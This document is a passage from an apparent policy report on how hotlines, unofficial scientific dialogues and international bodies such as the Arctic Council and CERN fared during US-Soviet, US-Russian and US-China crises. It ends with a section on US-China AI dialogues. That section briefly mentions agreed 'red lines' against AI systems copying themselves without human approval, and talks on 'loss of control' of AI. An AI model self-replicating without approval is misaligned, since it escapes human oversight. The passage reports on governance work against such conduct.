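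In 1983 the Soviet Union had wanted the earlier commission, which oversaw a treaty that Moscow valued. In 2022 Russia had little to lose by staying away, and it could later offer its return as a concession. Pifer (2023), in *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control*, rightly describes the postponement as an effect of the war, though the war affected the commission's work less than it affected what Russia hoped to get for taking part.

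### Lines for messages

Commissions deal with questions that can wait for months. For anything more urgent, or more routine, Washington and Moscow have five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who staffs it | What triggers a message |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Military operators and translators, on behalf of the leaders | A leader's decision |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | The two navies | A dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft |
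| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Duty officers at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry | An event listed in an agreement |
| Launch-notification agreement, 1988 | The same centres | A planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile |
| Line over Ukraine, 2022 | US European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry | A risk of a clash between the two forces |

The U.S.-Soviet hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders took hours. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells how Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, handed his telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hoped he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline carried typed text, which leaves time to translate and think, and was never the red telephone of popular image. Its operators sent each other test messages every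 hour.

The hotline's first serious use was in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards the scene. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria. In December 1979 Carter used it to send Brezhnev a sharp protest about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied with the false claim that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

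The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 17 July 1984 to add facsimile machines to the hotline, so that leaders could send maps and charts. Both sets of nuclear talks in Geneva had been suspended for more than seven months. The hotline talks had started in August 1983 and continued after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner and after the Geneva walkout. Neither side had to give up a weapon or defend the change to its public. Moscow did not accept a US proposal for a separate line between the two defence ministries.

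In the 1960s, American and Soviet naval crews followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. Under the 1972 agreement, ships watching the other side must keep a safe distance, and crews may not stage mock attacks or shine searchlights at a bridge. The two navies also share a set of signals. Each passes complaints to the other through a naval attaché, and admirals review the year's cases at an annual meeting that alternates between the capitals.

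By American counts, serious incidents between the two navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. Relations were improving anyway, so the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does not explain the whole decline. The admirals kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot an American officer in East Germany, and the quarrel that followed delayed that year's review, but the navies still held it. They had little reason to let political disputes stop the meetings, because their own sailors were at risk.

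The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were partly the idea of Senator John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement as navy secretary. They opened in April 1988. Duty officers work around the clock, mostly exchanging standard forms that report such things as where a missile is. In 2013 the two governments agreed that the centres could also handle messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel for an unusual message, a warning to Moscow against interfering in the American election.

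The 1988 launch agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch from land or a submarine, including the date, launch area and impact area. On 21 November 2024, Russia notified Washington through the centres about half an hour before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The agreement does not cover missiles of that range, so Russia had no duty to send a notice, but it evidently did not want American officers to mistake the launch for something worse.

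American and Russian officers opened their newest hotline on 1 March 2022, a week after the invasion of Ukraine. By late November, Reuters reported, they had used it once, when the American side raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. They did not use it when a missile killed two people in Poland that month, even though it was unclear for some hours whose missile it was. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to reach his Russian counterpart by other means and failed.

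### Why the lines lasted

The arrangements that lasted have narrow tasks and military or technical staff. They are used routinely, attract little publicity, and serve both sides about equally. These features may have helped them last, but the New START commission had most of them and still stopped meeting. The Special Verification Commission, which also did not last, had a narrow task and technical staff too.

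The Risk Reduction Centers are a better test of why some notices survive a crisis, because the same officers used the same equipment to send two kinds of message. In February 2023 Russia stopped sending New START notifications. In late March Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that all notifications had ended, but a day later Moscow said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. Staff, routine and publicity were the same for both kinds of message, so they cannot explain why Russia stopped one and kept the other.

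The two kinds of notice differed in who gained from them. When Russia reports that a mobile missile has left its factory, the United States learns something useful and Russia gets no direct benefit. When Russia reports a test launch, it also protects itself by making American radar crews less likely to mistake the test for an attack. The separate agreement behind the launch notices may also have helped preserve them. Either reason might have been enough, and one case cannot show which mattered more. The Oreshnik notice, which no agreement required, suggests that self-protection matters a good deal.

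Meetings are also easier to stop than communication lines. Before delegates can meet, two governments have to agree on a city, a date, visas and an agenda, and in 2022 Russia could object to almost any of these. A line stays open until somebody decides to close it, and closing it would look reckless and bring no advantage. If the officers on both ends keep sending test messages, the line can run for years without a minister having to make a new decision.

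Publicity matters less than the list suggests. The hotline is famous, and this has not harmed it. Publicity does harm when one government accuses another of cheating, because the accuser then finds it awkward to accept a quiet change of behaviour and the accused finds it humiliating to make one. Privacy therefore helped with the SA-5 radar, but it would not have been enough to settle the dispute over the 9M729 missile, which Russia wanted to keep.

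A hotline takes so little to maintain that its staying open is weak evidence that it does any good. The Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that the two presidents were not using their secure line. Ruhl points out that most hotline messages are secret and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the line. The Liberty message is as strong a case for hotlines as any. Johnson sent it because Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could see American aircraft taking off in the middle of a war. The Soviet fleet did not react to the aircraft, but it might have held back even without the message.

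## Scientists and unofficial dialogues

Governments control the official commissions and hotlines and can close them. Since the 1950s, scientists and former officials have also kept up their own contacts with counterparts in rival countries, often with private funding and always without the authority to commit their governments. A government in a dispute with a rival gains little by stopping these meetings, and many have continued while official talks were suspended. Their effect on policy is harder to judge.

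### Pugwash and Dartmouth

The Pugwash conferences are named after the village in Nova Scotia where the first one met in 1957, paid for by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Participants were supposed to attend as individuals, not as delegates of their countries, and they mostly avoided the press. American critics nevertheless called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its president, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

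Rotblat tried early on to connect Pugwash to official talks. In January 1960, when American, British and Soviet negotiators disagreed over the technical side of a nuclear test ban, he wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences proposing a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help the negotiators. The Academy had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation.

The Dartmouth Conference, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins started at Dartmouth College in 1960, brought together prominent citizens more than scientists. The Kettering Foundation, an American charity, became its main sponsor. The conference also kept meeting after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

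### The Academy's exception

The US National Academy of Sciences and its Soviet counterpart began exchanging scientists in 1959. By the mid-1970s each side was sending the other 167 person-months of visitors a year, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had become the country's best-known dissident, and he had been a foreign associate of the American academy since 1972.

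The academy's council responded in February by suspending all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. *Nature* reported in *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* that the first event affected was a conference on laser beams. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985. It let individual scientists decide according to their consciences whether to make visits, and it exempted a new dialogue on arms control, which it considered too important to stop.

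*US and Soviet Academies of Science* (Bukovsky Archive, 2016), a Soviet file, shows how the arms-control dialogue began. In May 1980, three months after the suspension, the American academy set up a 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) under Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology. Its members wanted to discuss security with Soviet scientists and pass recommendations to their governments without much publicity. They approached the Soviet Academy in June and again in August. The American academy's foreign secretary also hoped the new talks would help restore the meetings his side had broken off.

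On 16 December 1980 five secretaries of the Central Committee voted to let preliminary talks go ahead. They told the Soviet Academy to submit its delegates' names and instructions for the party's approval, once the Foreign Ministry had agreed to both.

The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981, five months before the governments opened the INF talks, and their first formal meeting in January 1982. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997) that they met in Washington in March 1983, a week before Reagan announced his missile defence programme. By 2004 they had met 30 times. The American committee added a dialogue with Chinese scientists in 1988 and one with Indian scientists in 1998, according to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*.

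Money also affected which contacts survived. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, paid for the general exchanges, and its budget cuts helped reduce them to 50 person-months a year by the early 1980s, so the decline was not entirely due to Afghanistan or Sakharov. The arms-control meetings were small, and the academies found the money for them separately.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

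Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and some of its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be testing in secret. Seismometers can detect underground explosions, but they have to be fairly close to detect very small ones. For decades Moscow had resisted letting foreigners near its test sites, which was one reason Kennedy and Khrushchev never agreed on a ban that covered underground tests.

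Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who advised Gorbachev, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that outsiders could monitor the halt in nuclear testing. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had the same idea. Von Hippel recounts in Project Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* (2021) that he brought Cochran to a meeting in Moscow in May 1986. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site.

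American researchers had the first station running near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan by 9 July, six weeks after the agreement, according to their own account in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. They started with surface instruments, but the permanent stations were to have seismometers in 300-foot boreholes, able to detect explosions of a few tons, far below the treaty's 150,000-ton limit on tests. The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), while the Soviet side built the stations in Kazakhstan.

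The project went less smoothly in Nevada, where the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method for measuring large explosions. Washington wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX as part of an older treaty. Moscow did not take up the offer and indicated that the seismologists were the wrong delegation for such a demonstration. The seismologists could still come to the United States and help the NRDC choose the sites, but they could not visit them. Other parts of the American government quietly helped the project. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied it, notes in *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that officials approved exports of sensitive equipment fairly smoothly while ordinary visas got stuck, because different middle-ranking offices handled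 them.

On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC thought its project had helped, since some moderate members of Congress saw it as a sign that Moscow had changed its mind about verification. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure in October, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Congress did halt American testing in 1992, and von Hippel traces that decision to the stations in Kazakhstan. But the collapse of the Soviet Union in between probably mattered more.

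The scientists continued their work after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987. In September, American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to see how well the stations could detect them.

Two years later Velikhov persuaded Gorbachev to let an NRDC team measure radiation from a real nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. The two governments disagreed over whether a treaty on strategic arms should cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and American officials said nobody could tell a nuclear missile from an ordinary one. The team sat on top of the launcher and measured the warhead's gamma rays, while Soviet scientists in a helicopter about 70 metres away detected its neutrons. Von Hippel says no country has let foreigners measure one of its warheads before or since. Even so, when the two governments signed START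 in 1991, they left these missiles to separate political declarations with no inspections.

### How an idea reaches a government

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* explains how the theory of arms control that Schelling and others developed became a treaty. Adler calls these specialists an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. In his account, Americans first worked out the theory among themselves. The American government then chose it over rival theories and took it into negotiations. Soviet officials gradually accepted it, and in 1972 the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty.

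Pugwash helped change Soviet views on limiting missile defences. Soviet participants did not at first see why anyone would want to limit defences, which seemed harmless. Their American colleagues argued that a defence able to block most of a retaliatory strike would bring back the temptation to strike first, and that the rival would build more missiles to get through it.

In Adler's theory, governments play the decisive role, since experts usually disagree and someone in power has to choose between them. Even the strategists he describes were an alliance of factions. His theory also suggests that an international network is of limited use until one side's experts have won the argument at home. Adler thinks partial agreements on security also taught both sides to expect diplomacy to continue in a crisis. The evidence from 1983 fits only partly, since Moscow walked out of three negotiations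 but kept attending the Standing Consultative Commission.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista uses Moscow archives and interviews to study the Soviet side. He concludes that foreign scientists, physicians and campaigners at times had a crucial influence on Soviet policy because they gave a closed society information and ideas it lacked. He also found that before 1989 few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but anyone who persuaded the leader could see policy change quickly. After 1989 scientists could campaign freely, but so could generals and weapons designers, and the scientists got less of what they wanted.

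Evangelista's argument is strongest on missile defence. After Reagan's speech of March 1983, the heads of the Soviet arms industry wanted a matching programme. Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to London before Gorbachev became leader. With advice from American colleagues, he and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev prepared a paper for Gorbachev on the dangers of copying the Americans. Gorbachev turned the industrialists down. This account comes from Sagdeev, who is describing his own success, and a leader short of money might have refused anyway. Still, Evangelista can point to Soviet officers who wanted to tie missile cuts to the American defence programme after the foreign minister was ready to separate the two, so there was a real dispute for the scientists to influence.

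### Whether leaders were using the scientists

One objection is that Soviet leaders had already decided what to do and used the scientists to promote it. On 9 July 1986, the day the Americans set up their first station, the party leadership approved a resolution on the seismic project that told the propaganda department to publicize the "new move", arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and get the American scientists on television, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986).

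The scientists in these dialogues were not very independent of their governments. Sagdeev says that he and his colleagues had to consult the Soviet government before meeting Americans. In 1982 Sakharov wrote from exile that Soviet delegates to Pugwash behaved like functionaries of a single bureaucracy. Western scientists had more freedom, though American members of Pugwash sometimes kept in close touch with the White House because this made them more interesting to the Soviet side. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from holding separate Pugwash talks with Soviet scientists.

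Gorbachev halted testing ten months before the NRDC agreement, so the project did not give him the idea of a test ban. But the scientists signed their agreement on 28 May, ministers wrote to the leadership about it on 25 June, and approval came on 9 July. The scientists therefore seem to have brought the proposal to let in foreign monitors to the politicians, unless Velikhov had already obtained Gorbachev's consent in private, which is quite possible.

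The American negotiator Paul Nitze instead thought the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection because it had come to believe that it would learn more than the Americans would. Evangelista replies that the Soviet Union got no inspections in return for its most striking concessions. In 1987, for example, Moscow let American visitors into the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk without getting access to an American radar. The experts among the visitors thought the Krasnoyarsk radar was best suited to early warning, and rejected both the Pentagon's claim that it could run a missile defence and the Soviet cover story.

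Propaganda can also bring real influence. A government that lets foreigners put instruments beside its test site to improve its image still gives them access. The academy committees offer a rough comparison, because some of the same scientists had been meeting since 1981 under three older Soviet leaders, with little visible effect on policy, before Gorbachev took over in 1985. The scientists probably influenced how he pursued arms control, especially on verification, but the evidence that they made him want it is much weaker. In his review of *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) claims only that Gorbachev's positions came from such groups "at least in part".

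### Where expert contacts broke

Expert contacts do sometimes break down. In the mid-1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories began an exchange with their Chinese counterparts on guarding nuclear material and detecting nuclear tests. In May 1999, a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. The same month, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The exchange ended, and it is hard to say which dispute alone would have been enough to end it. The exchange had depended on government employees and money at the same laboratories where the Cox committee said the spying had happened.

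The academy's dialogue with Chinese scientists survived the Cox report. In 2008 the two groups published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms because they had found the same English word often meant different things to the two sides.

The war in Ukraine has been harder on contacts with Russians. Direct flights from most Western countries stopped, and visas became difficult to get. An organiser may need a lawyer to check the sanctions lists before paying a Russian expert's hotel bill. In April 2022 Moscow closed the Carnegie Endowment's office there, which had been one of the main meeting places for Russian and Western specialists. A Russian law of July 2022 made "confidential cooperation" with foreign states or organisations a crime punishable by up to eight years in prison. Russian courts have also given hypersonics researchers from Novosibirsk long sentences for treason. Their colleagues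 insisted that the men had presented only material already cleared for publication.

In 1981, Soviet scientists needed the party's permission to meet Americans, and that permission also protected them. A Russian physicist invited to Vienna today can't be sure whether a prosecutor will object to the meeting years later.

Some contact has continued. The Deep Cuts Commission, which has Russian members, was still publishing joint statements nine months after the invasion. In 2021 von Hippel said that the academy committees were meeting regularly, and Sagdeev added that Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, was running some sessions on the American side. The National Academies still list the Russian dialogue among the committee's activities, but the list is undated, so it is poor evidence of how often anyone has met since 2022.

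### The AI dialogues

The longest-running US–China dialogue on AI began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) first brought together experts on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Former officials take part, including Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister, and Colin Kahl, once a senior Pentagon official.

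Recent rounds have covered specific issues. In Dubai in November 2025, the experts worked through two scenarios, one on armed groups or criminals using AI and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently (Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)). At the next round, in Munich in February 2026, they tried to settle what each side means by "loss of control" of an AI system (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026)).

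Their main joint product is a glossary in which American and Chinese experts each define the same terms, so readers can compare the definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has grown slowly, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one in January 2026. In Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms about risk but defined only nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

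The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical and include scientists from other countries. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit organisation, has organised five since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping to develop weapons. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

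Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, connects the two research communities. It has written papers with the Carnegie Endowment and hosted the safety forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. Its newsletter also follows what Chinese experts tell the Chinese public. In January 2026, for example, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at the Davos meeting for the official AI talks to resume, as aisafetychina reported in *China US launch AI dialogue*.

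Private foundations pay for most of the Western side of this work, as they did for parts of the Cold War networks.

| Network | Who paid | Hardest conditions it has faced |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Western private donors; the Soviet state for its own delegates | Cold War crises from 1961 onwards |
| Academy committees | The two academies, which raised money separately from the general exchanges | The 1980 suspension, the 1983 walkout, the war in Ukraine |
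| US–China laboratory exchange | The two governments | The Cox report, which it did not survive |
| Seismic project | NRDC; the Soviet Academy for the stations in Kazakhstan | American visa conditions, renewed Soviet testing |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation | The pandemic, the 2022 Taiwan crisis |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Western philanthropy | Two years without official AI talks |

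Brookings and Tsinghua have also met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Neither team then has to apply to the rival government for a visa. In 1986, Washington used visa restrictions to keep the Soviet seismologists away from the proposed sites.

### Did the AI work grow while officials stopped talking?

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that cooperation on AI between the U.S. and Chinese governments collapsed after January 2025, while cooperation between researchers intensified. Li gives three reasons: both countries face the same technical risks, no international scientific body assesses those risks, and the people involved know each other from places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

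The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has continued at its old pace, which is an achievement but gives little support to the idea of intensification. The first 12 rounds took place between October 2019 and February 2025, on average one every 5.8 months. The next two came within a year, or one every six months. Attendance was nearly 40 at the twelfth round, more than 30 at the thirteenth and over 40 at the fourteenth.

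There is better evidence that the range of contacts widened. In 2025 researchers from 11 countries signed a shared list of AI safety research priorities in Singapore, and in March 2026 the Safe AI Forum held a workshop with scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. Li also counts the launch of a Chinese research network on AI safety in February 2025. But the network's members are Chinese institutions, several of them close to the government, so its launch shows Chinese interest in the subject more than cooperation with Americans.

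Other unofficial dialogues between the two countries also continued. American and Chinese experts held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The AI channels may therefore have survived less because of anything special about AI than because experts could still travel between the two countries. The academy committees began their arms-control dialogue during a political freeze and kept it going for decades, contrary to Li's claim that arms-control channels, unlike those on AI, could not survive one.

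Li's reasons have weak points too. An international scientific report on AI risks now exists, led by Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, although it has less official standing than the UN's climate panel. Li illustrates the personal network with the careers of five people, but only one of them, Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse, went on to an organisation in Beijing.

The largest doubt is how severely the dialogue has been tested. Between 2024 and 2026 the two governments held no official AI talks, but their presidents met, flights continued and neither government made it dangerous to attend a conference. The dialogue has survived a few worse periods, such as the Taiwan crisis of 2022, when China cancelled several official dialogues with Washington, but it has never had to continue under sanctions on its members or during fighting between the two armed forces. The experience of Russian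 experts since 2022 is a better guide to what would happen under those conditions, and private funding would help little if American law forbade the payment.

Li admits that research cooperation has the least direct influence on policy, and that there is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the American body that sets technical standards. In Washington, the experts who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on competition with China mostly work in separate circles. Chinese participants are closer to their government, so they may have more influence at home, but American colleagues can't easily tell whether they are hearing a personal view. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* says that few Chinese experts now dare to contradict national policy. If Evangelista's point about centralised states holds for China, a few well-placed Chinese experts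 could still greatly influence policy, but only if a leader wanted to listen.

Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists an agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions among the dialogue's results. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The American government had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, so any influence the dialogue's experts had on the endorsement would have been in helping to secure China's consent. No public record shows whether they helped.

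In a similar case, shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed that the United States and China communicate better about major AI incidents. The two governments agreed on an AI incident channel in September. But Ruhl had argued for an AI hotline two years earlier, and by 2026 the idea was common in both countries.

An earlier failure weighs against large claims for the dialogue. When officials held their first AI meeting in May 2024, the experts had already been talking for four and a half years. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda (Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026)). An unofficial dialogue ought to be good at comparing expectations, but either nobody asked the experts or their advice did not get through.

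David Edelman, another former official in the group, defends unofficial talks more modestly. He says that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, and that experts can try out ideas that governments remain free to disown. That freedom makes the dialogues easy to keep going, but it also lets governments ignore them without consequence.

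## The boycotts of 2022 and the international bodies that kept working

International bodies are harder to ignore than unofficial dialogues because they have members, rules and often a permanent staff, and a quarrel between two governments need not stop the other members from working. Washington could end its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow by itself in February 2022. Larger bodies were disrupted when members refused to meet with Russia, when Russia withheld the consensus a body needed to act, or when members stopped funding and hosting joint work with Russian institutions.

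### Refusing to meet

The Arctic Council brings together the eight countries with Arctic territory and six organisations of Indigenous peoples. Its working groups study subjects such as pollution, wildlife and shipping. Its founders kept military security off the agenda in 1996, which helped the Council keep meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members announced they would pause their participation in all Council meetings. Russia held the rotating chair until May 2023, so carrying on as normal would have meant travelling to Russia for meetings under a Russian chairman.

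The seven returned to the Council's work in stages. In June 2022 they resumed projects that had no Russian participants. Norway took over the chair at an online meeting in May 2023, and that August all eight members agreed that the working groups could take decisions in writing. In February 2024 they let the working groups meet again by video. Diplomats could then approve projects such as a permafrost study without meeting Russian officials in person. The same month, Russia suspended its payments to the Council, pending the resumption of work with every member taking part.

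The return is far from complete. On the Council's thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, Kommersant described its work as largely frozen and recalled that people had once regarded it as the "shadow government of the Arctic".

The walkout in Geneva on 1 March 2022 was much shorter, lasting only as long as Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's video address to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum with 65 members. More than 100 diplomats from about 40 countries left as the address began. Envoys from China, Syria and Venezuela were among those who stayed. The protest interrupted no negotiations, because the Conference had not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

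### One state's objection

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022, two years late because of the pandemic. The last draft expressed grave concern about military activity around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied since March. Russia blocked the draft on the final day. Its delegate, Igor Vishnevetsky, said that other countries also disliked parts of the 36-page text, but no other delegation formally blocked it.

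The previous review, in 2015, had also ended without a document, after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. The war therefore explains what the parties disagreed about in 2022 better than it explains why they failed to agree on a document. The treaty remained in force, and the International Atomic Energy Agency continued its inspections.

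Consensus gets harder to reach as a body grows. Suppose each member independently has a one per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. A body of eight would then reach consensus 92 per cent of the time, and a body of 128 only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Real bodies reach consensus more often than this because few governments like to object alone. But a government that most other members have already condemned has less to lose by objecting, which is one reason a war makes vetoes more likely.

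A single member's objection can disrupt work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Their experts' meeting of 7 to 11 March 2022 began less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia complained that sanctions made it hard for its experts to travel and refused to let the meeting open formally.

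Other delegations were not convinced. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* (Acheson, 2022), Switzerland pointed out that it had no restrictions on Russian officials entering the country, and Britain recalled that it had not held up a conference three months earlier when pandemic rules kept it from attending. The argument took two of the five days. The Brazilian chairman, Flávio Soares Damico, then moved the talks into an informal format, which let delegates discuss three written proposals but gave the meeting no official status. He supported a request to keep the public webcast running, but Russia blocked that too, according to *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia*, an account by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban.

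Both accounts come from campaigners who want a treaty, but they agree on the details. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* records that Russia and other opponents had already stopped the experts from submitting a report in 2021, before the war. The invasion gave Russia a procedural complaint in addition to this existing disagreement.

Russia soon made a second complaint, about the European Union, which attends as an observer and often used its speaking time to condemn the war. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting without limits on observers, who also include campaign groups, so the three-day meeting went ahead informally (Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). Such disputes discouraged governments from presiding. The Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate a president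 for the 2026 review conference, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that willing candidates were hard to find.

### Ending joint work

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had worked with Soviet physicists since the 1960s and continued to do so after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In March 2022 its council of member states suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new projects with Russian institutions. The council let the existing cooperation agreement run until it expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 people with Russian affiliations lost their access, although those taken on by institutions elsewhere could stay.

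CERN's council made one exception, which Ukraine opposed. It kept CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because the institute is formally an international organisation, although Russia provides most of its money.

The European Space Agency also withdrew from a large joint project with Russia. Its Mars rover was due to leave in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land with Russian equipment. The agency suspended the launch in March 2022 and later ended the partnership. The rover will not launch before 2028.

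### What carried on

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it. A commission in Vienna nevertheless operates the treaty's monitoring system. About 300 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories around the world are working. They detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Russia hosts 32 of them, run by its own staff.

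On 2 November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a step he presented as matching the American position. Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running, and data continued to reach Vienna. The invasion of Ukraine had not stopped the data either. The network's seismic station at Malyn, north-west of Kyiv, worked through the first months of the war, and seismologists later used its recordings to identify more than 1,200 explosions in the surrounding region.

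The best-known gap in the Russian data followed a weapons-test accident on the White Sea in August 2019, not a dispute between governments. The accident killed five Russian nuclear specialists, and within days at least four Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped sending data. The operators blamed communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. The stations later resumed sending data, but it had been missing when other countries most wanted it.

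Russian engines and cargo ships raise the International Space Station's orbit and steer it away from debris. The American side supplies the gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way and most of its electricity. In July 2022 three cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of the Russian-backed regions in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked them. About a week later the two space agencies signed an agreement to carry each other's astronauts. An American flew on a Russian Soyuz that September, and a Russian flew on a SpaceX capsule in October.

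In the summer of 2022, Russia's space chief announced that his country would leave the International Space Station after 2024. In April 2023, Russia committed to staying until 2028. The worst disruption of those years was technical. A Soyuz docked to the station lost its coolant in December 2022, and its crew, including the American Frank Rubio, had to stay in orbit about six extra months.

### Why some bodies were harder to stop

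| Body | Who could stop it | After February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council | Any of 8 members | Paused, then partly resumed in writing and online |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review | Any of 191 parties | No final document |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Any of 128 parties | Delays, informal sessions, weaker texts |
| CERN | Its member states, by vote | Cooperation with Russia ended in 2024 |
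| Test-ban monitoring | Each host, for its own stations | Data continued |
| Space Station | The United States or Russia, by losing the station | Crews continued |
| Atomic Energy Agency | A majority of its governing board | Inspections continued |

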